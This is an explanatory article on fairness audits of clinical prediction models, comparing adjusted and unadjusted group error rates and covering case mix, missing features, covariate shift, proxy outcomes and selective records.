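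*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes test sets resampled to balance race while controlling for age and disease frequency. On the CheXpert dataset, the gaps between groups in recognising X-rays with no finding seemed to vanish after resampling, which suggests that they came from a difference in case mix. The model still did worse for Black patients on pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. This suggests a problem with the model, although an unmeasured difference between the patients could also explain the gap.

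### The objection to adjustment

Adjustment can hide harm when the case mix is itself the result of unfair treatment. Suppose older patients' symptoms look vague because doctors spend less time writing them down. The model makes 246 errors per 1,000 older patients and 110 per 1,000 younger ones, yet after adjustment it ranks as performing better on older patients. An older patient who goes home with a missed illness is still harmed, even if a younger patient with equally poor notes would have fared worse.

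Missing features cause a similar difficulty. The borderline group may have risks near 50% only because the hospital doesn't give that group a test that would separate ill people from healthy ones. The model is then the best possible for the available data, but the hospital could collect better data.

Adjusting for features can also hide the effects of poor training. Under covariate shift, even a very poor model that ignores group membership performs equally across groups for people with the same features, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. The adjusted gap is then zero even if the model does badly for one group because its developers had hardly any such cases to train on. For example, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment using only people aged 25 or under, and its accuracy in the general population was 66%. Their method correctly attributed the shortfall to differences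 in features, chiefly age, but they could still reduce it by training on more people of all ages, which raised accuracy to 73%.

Defenders of adjustment can argue that the unadjusted score doesn't show what to fix. If the model already makes the best use of the data, retraining it won't help the borderline group, and pressure to close the gap may only harm the other group. An adjusted comparison can also reveal missing features. In another test, Cai and colleagues trained an employment model in West Virginia without data on education. It was right for 70% of people there but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Much of the gap remained among people with the same recorded features, which suggested that a relevant feature was missing. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

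Both the adjusted and the unadjusted ranking depend on the recorded outcomes being right. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) examine models that predict a proxy instead of the outcome of interest, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of the need for it. If 300 people in each of two groups need care but the records show only 200 of those in the second group, a model that reproduces the records perfectly gets a perfect score for both groups. The 100 people it misses don't count as errors in either ranking.

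Selective records have the same effect. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, healthy people in both groups had an 80% chance of entering the data, while people with the outcome had a 50% chance in one group and 25% in the other. For someone with a true risk of 50%, a model that fitted those data perfectly would predict a risk of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. An audit on the same records would find the model perfectly calibrated. The auditor can discover the error only from outside information about how people enter the records.

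### Which score answers which question

The unadjusted score shows which groups have the most recorded errors when a hospital uses the model on its actual patients. A hospital deciding whether to deploy a model, or which patients to protect with extra checks, should rank groups by this score. The adjusted score shows whether the model does worse for a group than for other people with similar cases, which is more useful to a developer looking for a fault. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using both scores, with knowledge of the field guiding what to hold constant.

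The two rankings are most informative when they disagree. In the hospital example, older patients rank worst only before adjustment, so the auditor should look at how doctors record these patients' symptoms and whether a further test would help. Younger patients rank worst only after adjustment, which suggests that the model has a weakness with them that does not show in the unadjusted ranking because most of their cases are easy.
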